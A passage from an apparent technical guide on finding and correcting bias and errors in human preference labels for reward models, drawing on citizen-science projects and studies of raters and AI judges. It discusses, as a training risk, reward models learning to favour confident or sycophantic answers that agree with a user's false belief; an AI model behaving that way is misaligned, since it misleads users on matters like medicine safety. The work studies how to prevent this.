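The excess stayed on the S-wise side, so it came from the judging. Each count has a margin of about 25, so this sample is weak evidence by itself, but the average share of votes followed the same pattern. S-wise received 6.0% of votes and Z-wise 5.5% on the plain copies, and 5.9% and 5.6% on the mirror images.

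Land and colleagues compared votes on the mirror images with votes on plain copies shown over the same period, rather than with the original votes, because volunteers' behaviour changed from month to month, especially after a newsletter. A developer who tests raters this way should collect ratings of both versions at the same time.

The volunteers had rarely mistaken one direction for the other, but S-wise galaxies reached the 80% threshold more easily. Land and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold for Z-wise galaxies to 78%, which gave 18,467 Z-wise galaxies and 18,471 S-wise. They called this correction "rather crude" because the bias might vary with a galaxy's size, brightness or distance. The correction balances the totals but doesn't make the counts comparable within smaller groups.

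### Where the extra votes came from

Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, traced the bias to the earlier step of deciding whether a galaxy had visible arms. When that was unclear, volunteers who saw arms were more likely to report them as S-wise, though volunteers almost never disagreed about direction. The extra S-wise votes came from the elliptical and edge-on classes, not the Z-wise class.

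Hayes and colleagues used one program to classify direction and a separate one to identify spiral galaxies. When they mirrored 29,250 images, the first program's output reversed for all but five. They built the second program from measurements that contained no information about direction, and confirmed that those measurements could not predict direction better than chance.

| Who selected the spirals | Who judged their direction | S-wise | Z-wise |
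|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 25,625 | 24,572 |
| Volunteers | Program | 25,417 | 24,780 |
| Program | Volunteers | 19,829 | 19,743 |
| Program | Program | 19,800 | 19,772 |

The excess shrank when Hayes and colleagues replaced the volunteers' judgment of direction, and disappeared when they replaced the volunteers' selection of spirals. It is still unknown why people favoured S-wise, though the cause may have been human vision or the design of the website. Hayes and colleagues left the published votes uncorrected because a proper correction would have to adjust all six classes for every galaxy.

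The same thing can happen to preference data when raters skip items or a developer discards pairs with low agreement. Suppose the confident answer is right in 1,000 pairs and the cautious answer is right in another 1,000. Raters press "cannot tell" on 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, and label everything else correctly. The company keeps 900 labels that favour the confident answer and 700 that favour the cautious one, and a reward model can learn from them that confident answers tend to win. Every remaining label is correct, so an audit of those labels would find no errors. The company should also check which pairs are missing.

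### Mirrored tests for feedback

The simplest way to mirror an item is to swap the order of its two answers. Repeating the item unchanged is not enough. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gave an AI judge 493 requests twice without changing them, and the judge chose the same winner 98.6% of the time. When the order of the answers changed, about 9% of its verdicts flipped. In one of the two studies, flips in opposite directions cancelled out, so the average lean towards either position was close to zero.

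Other AI judges, tested in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), were less stable and kept their verdicts in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. They chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. A judge may change its verdict after a swap even if it wasn't guessing. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked AI models to choose between an original research proposal and a copy with a planted flaw. When a model chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice usually identified the flaw, and for the more capable models it did so more than 86% of the time.

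These figures are for AI judges, and human raters may differ. The swap is also easy to build into human raters' normal work by showing each order to half of them. This turns a preference for the first answer from a shared bias into nearly random error, but it doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the options in a scoring guide for AI judges. Balancing the order removed the position bias, but it clearly improved agreement with people only where that bias had been strong.

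Another test reverses the user's stated belief. One group of raters sees a user who assumes that the cold-and-flu powder is safe to take with paracetamol, and another sees a user who suspects that it isn't. Both groups see the same two answers, neither of which refers to the user's belief. Since the facts are the same, raters should choose the warning equally often in both groups. If they choose it 40% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second, they are rewarding agreement. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 170 judgments per group, each on a different pair of answers.

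The company can test the effect of tone by making the wrong answer sound less confident without changing its content. "Yes, they do different jobs" might become "I think so, since they do different jobs". If raters then choose the warning much more often, the confident tone had been misleading them. Editing the existing answer is safer than asking a model for a more cautious one, because the new answer may contain different errors, as happened in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Even a small edit can change the meaning, so a pharmacist should confirm that both versions would lead the user to do the same thing.

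Each rater should see only one version of a pair, chosen at random, because people who notice the repetition may try to be consistent. Each test also detects only the bias it was built for. Raters who don't know that the powder contains paracetamol would choose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the answers or what the user believes.

Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor substitute for these tests. Wu had 50 crowdworkers choose between two AI answers and then justify their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. The crowdworkers didn't report 91% of these switches, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. The page didn't show the other answer for comparison, and some people may have noticed the switch without saying so. Still, a convincing explanation is weak evidence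 that the rater had good reasons when choosing.

### Tracing harm to individual labels

If a developer has a small set of trusted labels, influence functions can help find suspicious labels in a much larger dataset. They estimate what would happen to the reward model's loss on the trusted set if one training label counted slightly more:

influence of a label = −(gradient of trusted loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of that label's loss)

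A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves, and so how far the parameters would move. A positive result means the label makes the model worse at predicting the trusted labels. The exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so Min, Lee and colleagues approximate it in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) and compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

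The researchers tested the method on two samples of 15,000 answer pairs from Anthropic's early preference dataset. In one, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In the other, they flipped 4.17% to favour the answer that two AI models had scored as more sycophantic. They then trained a reward model on each sample and checked whether influence scores could identify the flipped labels.

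| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the trusted set | 2,629 | 171 |
| Chance that a flipped label scores above an unflipped one | 80% | 71% |
| Unflipped labels wrongly flagged when 80% of flipped ones are caught | 34% | 51% |

Several standard methods for finding unusual or mislabelled data did worse, scoring 53 to 62% on the measure in the second row, where guessing gives 50%. But flipped labels were rare, so most of the labels that influence scores flagged were false alarms. To catch 80% of the length flips, a reviewer would need to read about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only one in seven would be a flip. For sycophancy, it would take about 7,800 pairs, and one in 16 would be a flip. Influence scores are therefore better for deciding what to review first than for correcting labels automatically.

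The method also found mistakes in the original labels. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful length scores without seeing the labels. They disagreed with the label on 47, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33.

### What artificial flips leave untested

Min and colleagues chose each trusted set to match a bias they already knew they were looking for. For length bias, they used existing pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. When they instead used pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, the chance of ranking a flipped label above an unflipped one fell to 20%, far worse than guessing. The method finds labels that conflict with the trusted set, whether or not the trusted set is right.

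A trusted set can be small, but it has to resemble the training data. About 50 pairs worked nearly as well as the full sets, but when the trusted pairs came from a different dataset, the result for length fell from 80% to 62%. If the medicine company's trusted set contained only ordinary questions, it might be little help with confident wrong answers. Artificial flips are also rarer than the mistakes in that example, where 60% of the labels on misleading pairs are wrong. Nobody has shown that the method works as well when a bias dominates a whole type of item.

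Reversing the most suspicious labels can also create the opposite bias. After Min and colleagues reversed 9.84% of the labels in the length experiment, the retrained model's accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, but fell from 45% to 38% on pairs where the longer one was. Even a model trained on the original labels was right only about 49% of the time across both groups, so this experiment shows little about whether the repair produces a useful reward model. The sycophancy results are more encouraging, with accuracy across both groups rising from about 64% to 70%, though on only 321 pairs.

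### Monitoring and paying raters

A developer can also monitor each rater by comparing their labels with an expert's, or by showing them some items twice. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out how much each method reveals about η, the share of items that a rater judges carefully instead of flipping a coin. The chance of agreement is

with an expert: (1 + c × η) / 2

with the rater's own earlier label: (1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

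Here c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert tend to favor the same answer, and δ allows for inconsistency even when the rater is careful. If careful raters and the expert each choose the better answer 80% of the time, c is 0.36. A rater who is careful on 90% of items would then agree with the expert 66% of the time, and one who is careful on 60% would agree 61% of the time. With δ = 0.1, the same two raters would repeat their own labels 91% and 77% of the time. Because this second gap is much larger, telling the two raters apart by their repeated labels takes only about a tenth as many items as by their agreement with the expert.

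On three of four real datasets, Liu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater, because most pairs are close calls. That is a large share of the work of someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, so the company might do better to have the expert label the pairs instead. Gold items with clear answers reduce the number of checks needed, and when all raters share a bias, the company can pool their results.

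Filtering annotators by self-consistency misses steady biases and can also introduce bias. In one dataset of harm ratings, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings may be arithmetical, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to vary. Whether such filtering improves a reward model is still unknown.

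Raters who are paid for performance adjust their effort to the test. With a fixed pass mark, checking more items reduces the role of luck, so a rater can safely aim closer to the mark. The golden-questions study by Liu and colleagues therefore chooses the pass mark and the number of items together. A company should set the mark at the quality it wants, rather than at a minimum it hopes most raters will exceed. The items that determine the bonus should also include the types that are likely to mislead raters, and raters should have the time and sources needed to check them. Otherwise the bonus rewards accuracy only on easy questions.

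### When the expert is wrong

Experts make mistakes too, and a large group can sometimes catch them. Land and colleagues compared the volunteers' verdicts with a catalogue by a professional who had judged about 2,800 galaxies by eye. The two gave opposite directions for ten galaxies. After re-examining the images, the researchers attributed all ten conflicts to errors in the professional's catalogue.

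Whether to trust the expert or the majority depends on the type of item. Suppose the medicine company's pharmacist is right 95% of the time on every type of pair and makes mistakes independently of the raters. On ordinary pairs, the majority of five raters is right 94.2% of the time, so the pharmacist is wrong in 46% of their disagreements. On the misleading pairs, the pharmacist is wrong in only about 2% of disagreements. Counting every disagreement as a rater's mistake would therefore penalise raters for many correct labels on ordinary pairs, while always siding with the majority would discard nearly everything the pharmacist had found.

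The company can ask a second pharmacist to judge the disputed pairs without seeing either verdict. The second pharmacist should also check some pairs on which the first pharmacist and the raters agreed, because they may all have relied on the same outdated reference. If the two pharmacists still disagree about a pair after comparing their sources, it has no known answer and shouldn't serve as a gold item.

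## Telling mistakes from differences of taste

Two pharmacists who agree on every fact may choose different answers because one likes a brief warning and the other a full explanation. A developer who "corrects" one of their labels removes a fair opinion from the data, but accepting every dissenting label as an opinion will train the model on factual mistakes. The labels alone rarely show whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or a difference of taste.

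### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two public datasets in which several raters judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair and could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores. They called a pair divided if raters favoured opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Agreement between raters, measured with a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

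The researchers then sorted samples of divided pairs by cause, often giving a pair more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
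| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and they conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than raters' errors. The 75% figure doesn't establish that, because the causes overlap. The percentages in each column of their table add up to about 160%, so a pair of answers can differ in length and also contain a false statement that some raters missed. A preference for length can be a taste or a mistake, since some raters want more detail and others wrongly take length as a sign of accuracy. Even an error in an answer doesn't prove that a rater who preferred it erred, since the rater may have noticed the error and thought it minor.

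Frequent disagreement does not prove that tastes differ, either. If four raters made a two-way choice and each chose wrongly at random on 12% of pairs, at least one would disagree with the others on about 40% of pairs. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat all disagreement as error. One pair it describes is two poems about refried beans, and a rater who prefers either poem is not making a mistake.

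### How reward models score divided pairs

Developers usually train on the majority's choice, so a 3–1 vote produces the same label as a 4–0 vote. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. One model learned to predict the combined 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. The table shows the difference between its scores for the two answers.

| Raters' verdicts | Average gap in predicted score |
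|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Favoured opposite answers | 1.22 |
| Significantly favoured opposite answers | 1.34 |
| Mostly called a tie | 0.86 |

The reward model scored one answer above the other by almost as much when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training it on each rater's label separately didn't fix this. A policy trained on these rewards learns one side's taste as if everyone shared it.

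A single score per answer also can't represent the difference between indifference and conflict. Two answers may score the same because everyone finds them equally good, or because half the raters strongly prefer each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a distribution of rewards. For each answer, the model gives an average μ and a spread σ, and the difference between answers A and B follows a bell curve with

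mean = μ_A − μ_B and variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar answers alike. A difference in reward of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share of each verdict closer to its actual share among raters. If two answers have the same average reward and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.25, the model predicts that 95% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split evenly between the two answers.

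These models predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary ones, but they were only modestly better at finding pairs that divided raters. They ranked a significantly divided pair above an agreed one 58 to 65% of the time. Ordinary models did so 44 to 49% of the time when a small score gap was treated as the sign of division, which is worse than guessing. A developer could use the newer models to decide which pairs need more raters, but they are not accurate enough to settle individual cases.

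Later designs refine the idea. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also predicts an average and a spread, and trains on the split of votes among several raters. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a separate probability to each possible rating, so its prediction can have two peaks. If half the raters would give an answer 2 out of 9 and the other half 8, a bell curve would peak around 5, a score none of them would give. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the peaks match real groups of raters.

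The distribution of votes doesn't show why people voted as they did. In the medicine example, raters split 60–40 on pairs with a confident wrong answer, and a distributional model would learn that the paracetamol warning is divisive. It would be a mistake to discard such pairs, the way the original release of HelpSteer2 discarded samples on which raters strongly disagreed. If the medicine company drops every pair on which its five raters split 3–2, it loses 26% of the ordinary pairs and 58% of the misleading ones. The majority is wrong on 79% of the misleading pairs that remain, up from 68%, because most of the correct majorities were 3–2 and were dropped.

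AI judges are just as decisive on pairs that divide raters, which matters when developers use them to test a finished model. In MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, an AI judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues also used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. Some of these prompts were unclear, and for six of them one of the tested models asked the user to clarify. The AI judge marked that response as the loser five times. A medicine assistant that asks "Which powder do you have?" could lose points the same way.

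### What published noise rates measure

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, make the opposite assumption, that each answer has one true preference value and any label departing from it is noise. To estimate how common such labels are, they use Cleanlab, an open-source program for finding label errors. A classifier learns to predict the labels, and Cleanlab flags the labels that the classifier contradicts with enough confidence.

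| Dataset | What the original label records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | How harmful one answer is | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | How helpful one answer is | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | An AI's overall score for one answer | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early dataset) | Which of two answers is better | 38.97% |
| SHP | Which of two Reddit comments got more votes | 47.77% |

These figures estimate how often a classifier disagreed with the labels, which may be a poor measure of how often raters were wrong. The two high rates are for the two datasets of comparisons. Pan and colleagues train their reward models on single answers, so they probably recorded each comparison as one good answer and one bad one. But the better of two answers may still be bad, as the audit of Anthropic's red-team data showed. A classifier given only the winner may then rate it as bad even though the rater chose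 correctly. If the classifier can't distinguish winners from losers, it will disagree with about half the labels, close to the estimate of 47.77%, even when every label is correct.

In the influence-function experiments, people who re-judged random pairs from Anthropic's data disagreed with fewer labels (13% and 33%). Even these figures include differences of taste as well as mistakes.

The classifier can also learn the raters' bias. Suppose the medicine company trains one on all 50,000 of its labels, and the classifier always predicts the answer that most raters would choose. It flags 8,000 labels on ordinary pairs, all of them wrong. On the misleading pairs, it flags the 4,000 correct labels and misses the 6,000 wrong ones. The estimated noise rate is 24%, close to the true 28%, but a third of the flagged labels are correct. If the company reversed every flagged label, it would end up with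 the same labels as a majority vote among unlimited raters, and every misleading pair would be labeled wrongly.

A low rate doesn't prove quality either, because a bias that nearly all raters share is easy to predict. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the three datasets with low rates as reliable ground truth in their experiments. Their description of the flagging doesn't specify which classifier made the predictions, which makes the figures harder to interpret. Developers who want to use such an estimate should repeat it with a different classifier and have people with access to sources re-judge 100 flagged and 100 unflagged labels. If the second classifier flags mostly different labels, the estimate depends more on the classifier than on the raters.

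### Is dissent information or noise?

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators can carry information, for example about an ambiguous item. Barbara Plank later introduced the term "human label variation" for differences that have valid reasons. Gordon and colleagues applied this view in 2022 with jury learning, in which a model predicts how individual annotators would label an item and the developer decides whose votes make up the jury. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a political concern, citing evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, so that the method of combining votes determines whose interpretation the model can learn.

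Other researchers see disagreement mainly as an obstacle to finding a shared preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists disagreement and subjective judgment among the causes of annotation errors. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) makes the narrower, more defensible claim that disagreement can indicate error where only one label can be correct. For example, if two raters disagree about whether a powder contains paracetamol, one of them is wrong.

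*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) offers some evidence that conflicting labels can contain a shared preference. Reward models trained on such labels still did well on test items where several reviewers agreed. On test items with a single review, they scored hardly better than untrained models, apparently because the labels were too noisy. However, testing only on items where people agree can't show that dissenters on the other items were mistaken.

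The same dataset can contain both mistakes and differences of taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* emphasises a third possibility, that some raters have no preference until they are asked for one and then make it up on the spot, so their labels are neither errors nor settled tastes.

### Asking raters to review their labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated errors from valid variation by asking annotators to review their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense.

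In one item, annotators judged whether the claim that newspaper inserts can cost as much as $5 follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. The text said that inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents". The annotators had given all three labels. On review, those who had chosen "follows" and "contradicts" rejected their own reasons, which left only "neither". Two colleagues still accepted the withdrawn reason for "contradicts", so peer approval would have kept a label that its own author considered wrong.

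When annotators reconsidered their own label-and-reason pairs, they rejected about 11% of them. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.5. Much of the original disagreement was therefore error, but a good deal of it remained. Software was poor at separating errors from real disagreement. Methods that track how a model learns each label scored 18 to 23 on a measure where random guessing scores 15, and GPT-4, which also saw the reasons, scored 31. The other annotators' judgments of the reasons scored 47.

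The annotators were mostly linguistics students working on a task with fairly clear rules, so crowdworkers comparing chatbot answers might withdraw more labels or fewer. Some of the annotators may also have given in to a colleague's persuasive argument. People also don't withdraw a wrong label that they still believe is right, which limits the method on questions about medicines unless the review also shows them the facts.

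### What repeated judgments can reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that when each anonymous rater makes one forced choice, some causes of disagreement produce identical data, so no analysis of the labels can tell them apart. For example, a 50–50 split could come from people who would choose at random every time, from two camps with firm opposite preferences, or from people who find the answers equal but have to pick one.

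An option to abstain or call a tie shows how many people have no preference. Asking the same rater twice shows how much of the disagreement lasts:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two raters disagree − rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice)

On an evenly split pair, two raters disagree half the time. The measure is 0 if people choose at random, because they also contradict themselves half the time, and 1 if they have firm, opposing preferences, because they never contradict themselves. Estimating it for a single pair takes many judgments, and the paper's simulations used 512 single choices per pair plus up to 64 repeats. A developer can instead average the measure over many pairs of the same type. The repeats should come weeks later, so that people don't remember their first choice.

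The paper suggests averaging out disagreement that doesn't last and personalising answers where it does. It also warns that lasting disagreement isn't always a legitimate difference in values. In the medicine example, suppose 60% of raters firmly believe that the powder is safe with paracetamol and 40% know that it isn't. Two raters disagree 48% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so lasting disagreement is 0.96. Personalising the answers would then mean telling the mistaken 60% that the combination is safe.

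### Safety judgments in different groups

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known data on group differences. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers recruited for a balance of age, gender and ethnic group, and later removed 19 people whose work looked careless, such as those who gave every conversation the same label. Of the remaining judgments, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

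Latine raters agreed most among themselves by a chance-corrected measure, but white raters agreed most by the share who gave the most popular answer. A safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Random mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. The experts may have recognised dangers that the crowd missed or applied a stricter standard. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from rater error and poor task design needs more work.

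Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured how much of the variation between raters group membership explains in eight safety datasets, including another part of DICES with raters from India and the United States. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity helped predict ratings in six of the eight, but accounting for these traits reduced the variation between raters by only about 5% on average. Cultural region, based on a worldwide survey of values, had an effect of similar size.

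Group differences are therefore real, but most differences between individuals have other causes. The small average effect of group can hide large effects on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of items were culturally sensitive, meaning that raters chosen without regard to culture would probably label them safe, though people from some cultural backgrounds consider them unsafe. The same problem arises when people disagree over whether a red-team attack succeeded.

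### A procedure for sorting disagreements

A developer can sort a sample of divided pairs from each type of question by asking four things in order:

1. **Is there a checkable fact?** Someone with access to sources checks the claims in both answers before seeing the votes. If the raters disagree only about length or tone, and both answers are accurate, there is nothing to correct.
2. **Do raters change their minds when they see the fact?** Raters on both sides should see the source, since the minority may be right, but not the votes or an expert's verdict. A comparison group judges the pair again without the source. If 70 of 100 raters switch after reading the powder's ingredients and only 15 of 100 switch without them, the source changed about 55 minds.
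3. **Does the split follow a stable group?** The developer repeats some items with the same raters and checks whether any group difference reappears on new items. A stable split may reflect values, but a group can also share a false belief, so this question can't replace the factual check. If no group stands out, the dissenters may still have firm individual tastes.
4. **Would a clearer prompt remove the split?** New raters see either the original prompt or one that states the missing detail, such as the name of the powder or how much explanation the user wants. If agreement rises sharply with the clearer prompt, raters had been answering different questions.

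The medicine company should correct labels that rest on a false belief, even if most raters share it. If raters split by group or personal taste, it should keep their individual votes instead of a single winner. If the prompt was unclear, it can train the assistant to ask a clarifying question or cover both readings.

Some raters will accept that an answer contains an error and still prefer it, perhaps because it is friendlier. If the error could hurt someone, the company may reasonably overrule them. It should record the override as a decision about what the assistant ought to do, because counting the preference as a mistake would overstate the raters' error rate.

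## Combining judgments from raters of unequal skill

When a preference pair has a true label but its raters disagree, the developer must combine their votes into one label. The simplest method counts every vote equally. The alternative gives more weight to better raters, which requires identifying them first. Citizen-science projects, in which volunteers sort images or report sightings, have tried both methods on a large scale and can often check the results against experts' answers.

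### Counting every vote equally

Snapshot Serengeti is a website where volunteers identify the animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. More than 28,000 people labelled 1.51 million images, choosing from 48 species and groups (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016, *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*). The volunteers had no formal training and took no test. For each image, the project kept the most common answer.

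The volunteers' combined answer matched the experts' verdict on 97.9% of a random sample of 3,829 images. A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time, and a single expert matched the expert consensus on 96.6% of images. Five votes gave about 90% accuracy, ten gave 95%, and twenty came close to 98%. More than a third of the remaining errors were on images that the experts couldn't identify either.

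The project collected fewer votes on easy images. It retired an image when:

- the first five volunteers all chose "nothing here";
- ten volunteers in total had chosen "nothing here";
- ten volunteers had given the same species;
- or, failing all of these, the image had 25 species labels.

A developer could do the same with preference pairs, but stopping early is risky when raters share a bias. If the medicine company stopped whenever the first three raters agreed, it would stop on 28% of the misleading pairs and mislabel 77% of the pairs it stopped on.

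Accuracy also varied widely between species. The vote was right on every giraffe and hippopotamus in the sample, but on only 70% of jackals and 50% of aardwolves. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, which are extremely rare, accuracy stayed low even with 30 votes. Volunteers get little practice with rare animals and are especially eager to report them. Mistakes about these animals barely affect the overall accuracy because they appear in so few images. A developer therefore has to audit rare kinds of item separately. Swanson and colleagues did this by having experts check extra images that the vote had labelled as rare species.

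### Choosing what experts should review

Swanson and colleagues tested three measures of how far to trust a vote. *Fraction support* is the share of volunteers who chose the winning answer. *Fraction blank* is the share who saw nothing in an image that the vote said contained an animal. *Evenness* measures how widely the votes spread over the species that volunteers named:

evenness = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln S

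Here S is the number of species named and p is each species' share of the votes. Evenness is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes are equally split. With 7 votes for wildebeest, 5 for buffalo and 3 for topi, wildebeest wins with 47% support, but evenness is 0.95. With 14 votes for wildebeest and 1 for buffalo, evenness is 0.35.

The winning answer was right on 99.8% of images with evenness below 0.5, but on only 85% of those above 0.5 and 71% of those above 0.75. Fraction blank best predicted whether experts could identify the animal at all. For a study of a rare species, Swanson and colleagues recommend that an expert inspect every image that the vote assigned to that species with evenness above 0.5. They also recommend checking the doubtful images of similar-looking species to find animals that the vote missed.

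Sending close votes to an expert works less well when many raters make the same mistake. Suppose the medicine company sends every 3–2 split to its pharmacist, who is right 95% of the time. The pharmacist reviews 3,200 of the 10,000 pairs, including about 1,100 of the 1,828 whose majority label is wrong. After the review, about 890 labels are wrong. Of these, 674 are on misleading pairs that the pharmacist never saw because four or five raters chose the wrong answer.

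### Weighting votes by tested skill

Space Warps asks volunteers to find gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or groups of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or multiple images. In the first search (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015, *Space Warps*), about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million judgments on 430,000 images. The project mixed in planted images, some with a simulated lens and some that experts had found to contain no lens, and immediately told volunteers whether they had judged these correctly. The share of planted images was two in five at first and later fell to one in ten.

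Software used the planted images to estimate how often each volunteer marked a real lens (the hit rate) and how often they marked an empty image (the false-alarm rate). For each rate, it added one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer, so that newcomers started at 50% on both and had no influence. A volunteer who marked 7 of 8 planted lenses and left 17 of 18 empty images unmarked would have a hit rate of 8/10, or 80%, and a false-alarm rate of 2/20, or 10%.

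Each new verdict updates the odds that an image contains a lens, by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this verdict if there is a lens) / (chance of this verdict if there isn't)

Lenses are rare, so every image started with a 0.0002 probability of containing one. If the volunteer just described marks the image, the odds are multiplied by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the probability rises to about 0.0016. If the volunteer passes over it, the odds are multiplied by 0.2/0.9, and the probability falls to about 0.00004. Six marks from such volunteers would raise the probability to 98%, above the 95% at which the project counted a detection. Six passes would lower it below one in ten million, the limit at which the project retired an image. In practice, images needed about ten judgments to reach either limit.

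Keeping two rates lets the same person's "yes" and "no" count differently. A cautious volunteer might find only half of all lenses but mark just 1% of empty images. A "yes" from this person multiplies the odds that an image contains a lens by 50, while a "no" roughly halves them. Someone who guesses at random has no effect on the odds, and someone who is usually wrong is still useful, because the software learns to treat their answers as evidence for the opposite.

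Weighting made a large difference on the planted images. In the second, harder stage of the search, the best analysis found over 85% of the simulated lenses with no false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues gave every volunteer the same fixed rates, which amounts to simple voting, the detection rate never reached 60%. The test used only 152 simulated lenses and 201 empty images.

### From planted lenses to real ones

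Volunteers did worse on real lenses than on simulated ones. According to the companion paper by More, Verma and colleagues (2015), *SPACE WARPS*, the search found about 65% of the lenses already known in that part of the sky and 29 promising new candidates. Marshall and colleagues had expected this gap, having left out hard-to-spot simulated lenses because clear examples teach better. Counting only the most expert volunteers raised recovery to 80% but let in more false candidates.

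Space Warps has since helped to search images from the European space telescope Euclid. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,000 "definite" or "probable" lenses. Neural networks screened 68 million objects, volunteers judged 300,000 of them, and researchers graded about 30,000. In the main search, about 4,300 of the 10,600 high-grade candidates reached the researchers only because volunteers picked them out. The main search found an estimated 73% of the definite lenses, but only 34% of the definite and probable ones together. Many lenses were missed because the researchers had limited time, so an image needed a very high score from the volunteers to go further.

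The volunteers' scores are also not true probabilities, and Holloway and colleagues treat them only as scores. One reason is that the planted lenses are simulated. Another, which applies equally to preference data, is that the calculation multiplies the evidence from each vote as if mistakes were independent. If an image misleads many volunteers in the same way, the odds move much too far.

### Estimating skill without known answers

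Most preference datasets contain no gold items. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that estimates raters' skill and the true labels together, using only the raters' labels. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the true label of each item, such as the share of votes for each answer.
2. Use these guesses to build a table for each rater, showing how often that rater gives each label when A is the true label and when B is. An item that is 70% likely to be A counts as 0.7 of an A item and 0.3 of a B item.
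3. Estimate how common each true label is by averaging the guesses over all items.
4. Recalculate the probability of each item's true label from the raters' tables, using Bayes' rule as in Space Warps.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round raises the probability of the observed labels under the model or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

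Suppose two raters are each right 60% of the time and an expert is right 90%. If their mistakes are independent and the two possible labels are equally common, the best weight for each vote is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. The weights are 0.41, 0.41 and 2.20, so the expert's vote decides the label even when both others disagree. The combined label is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

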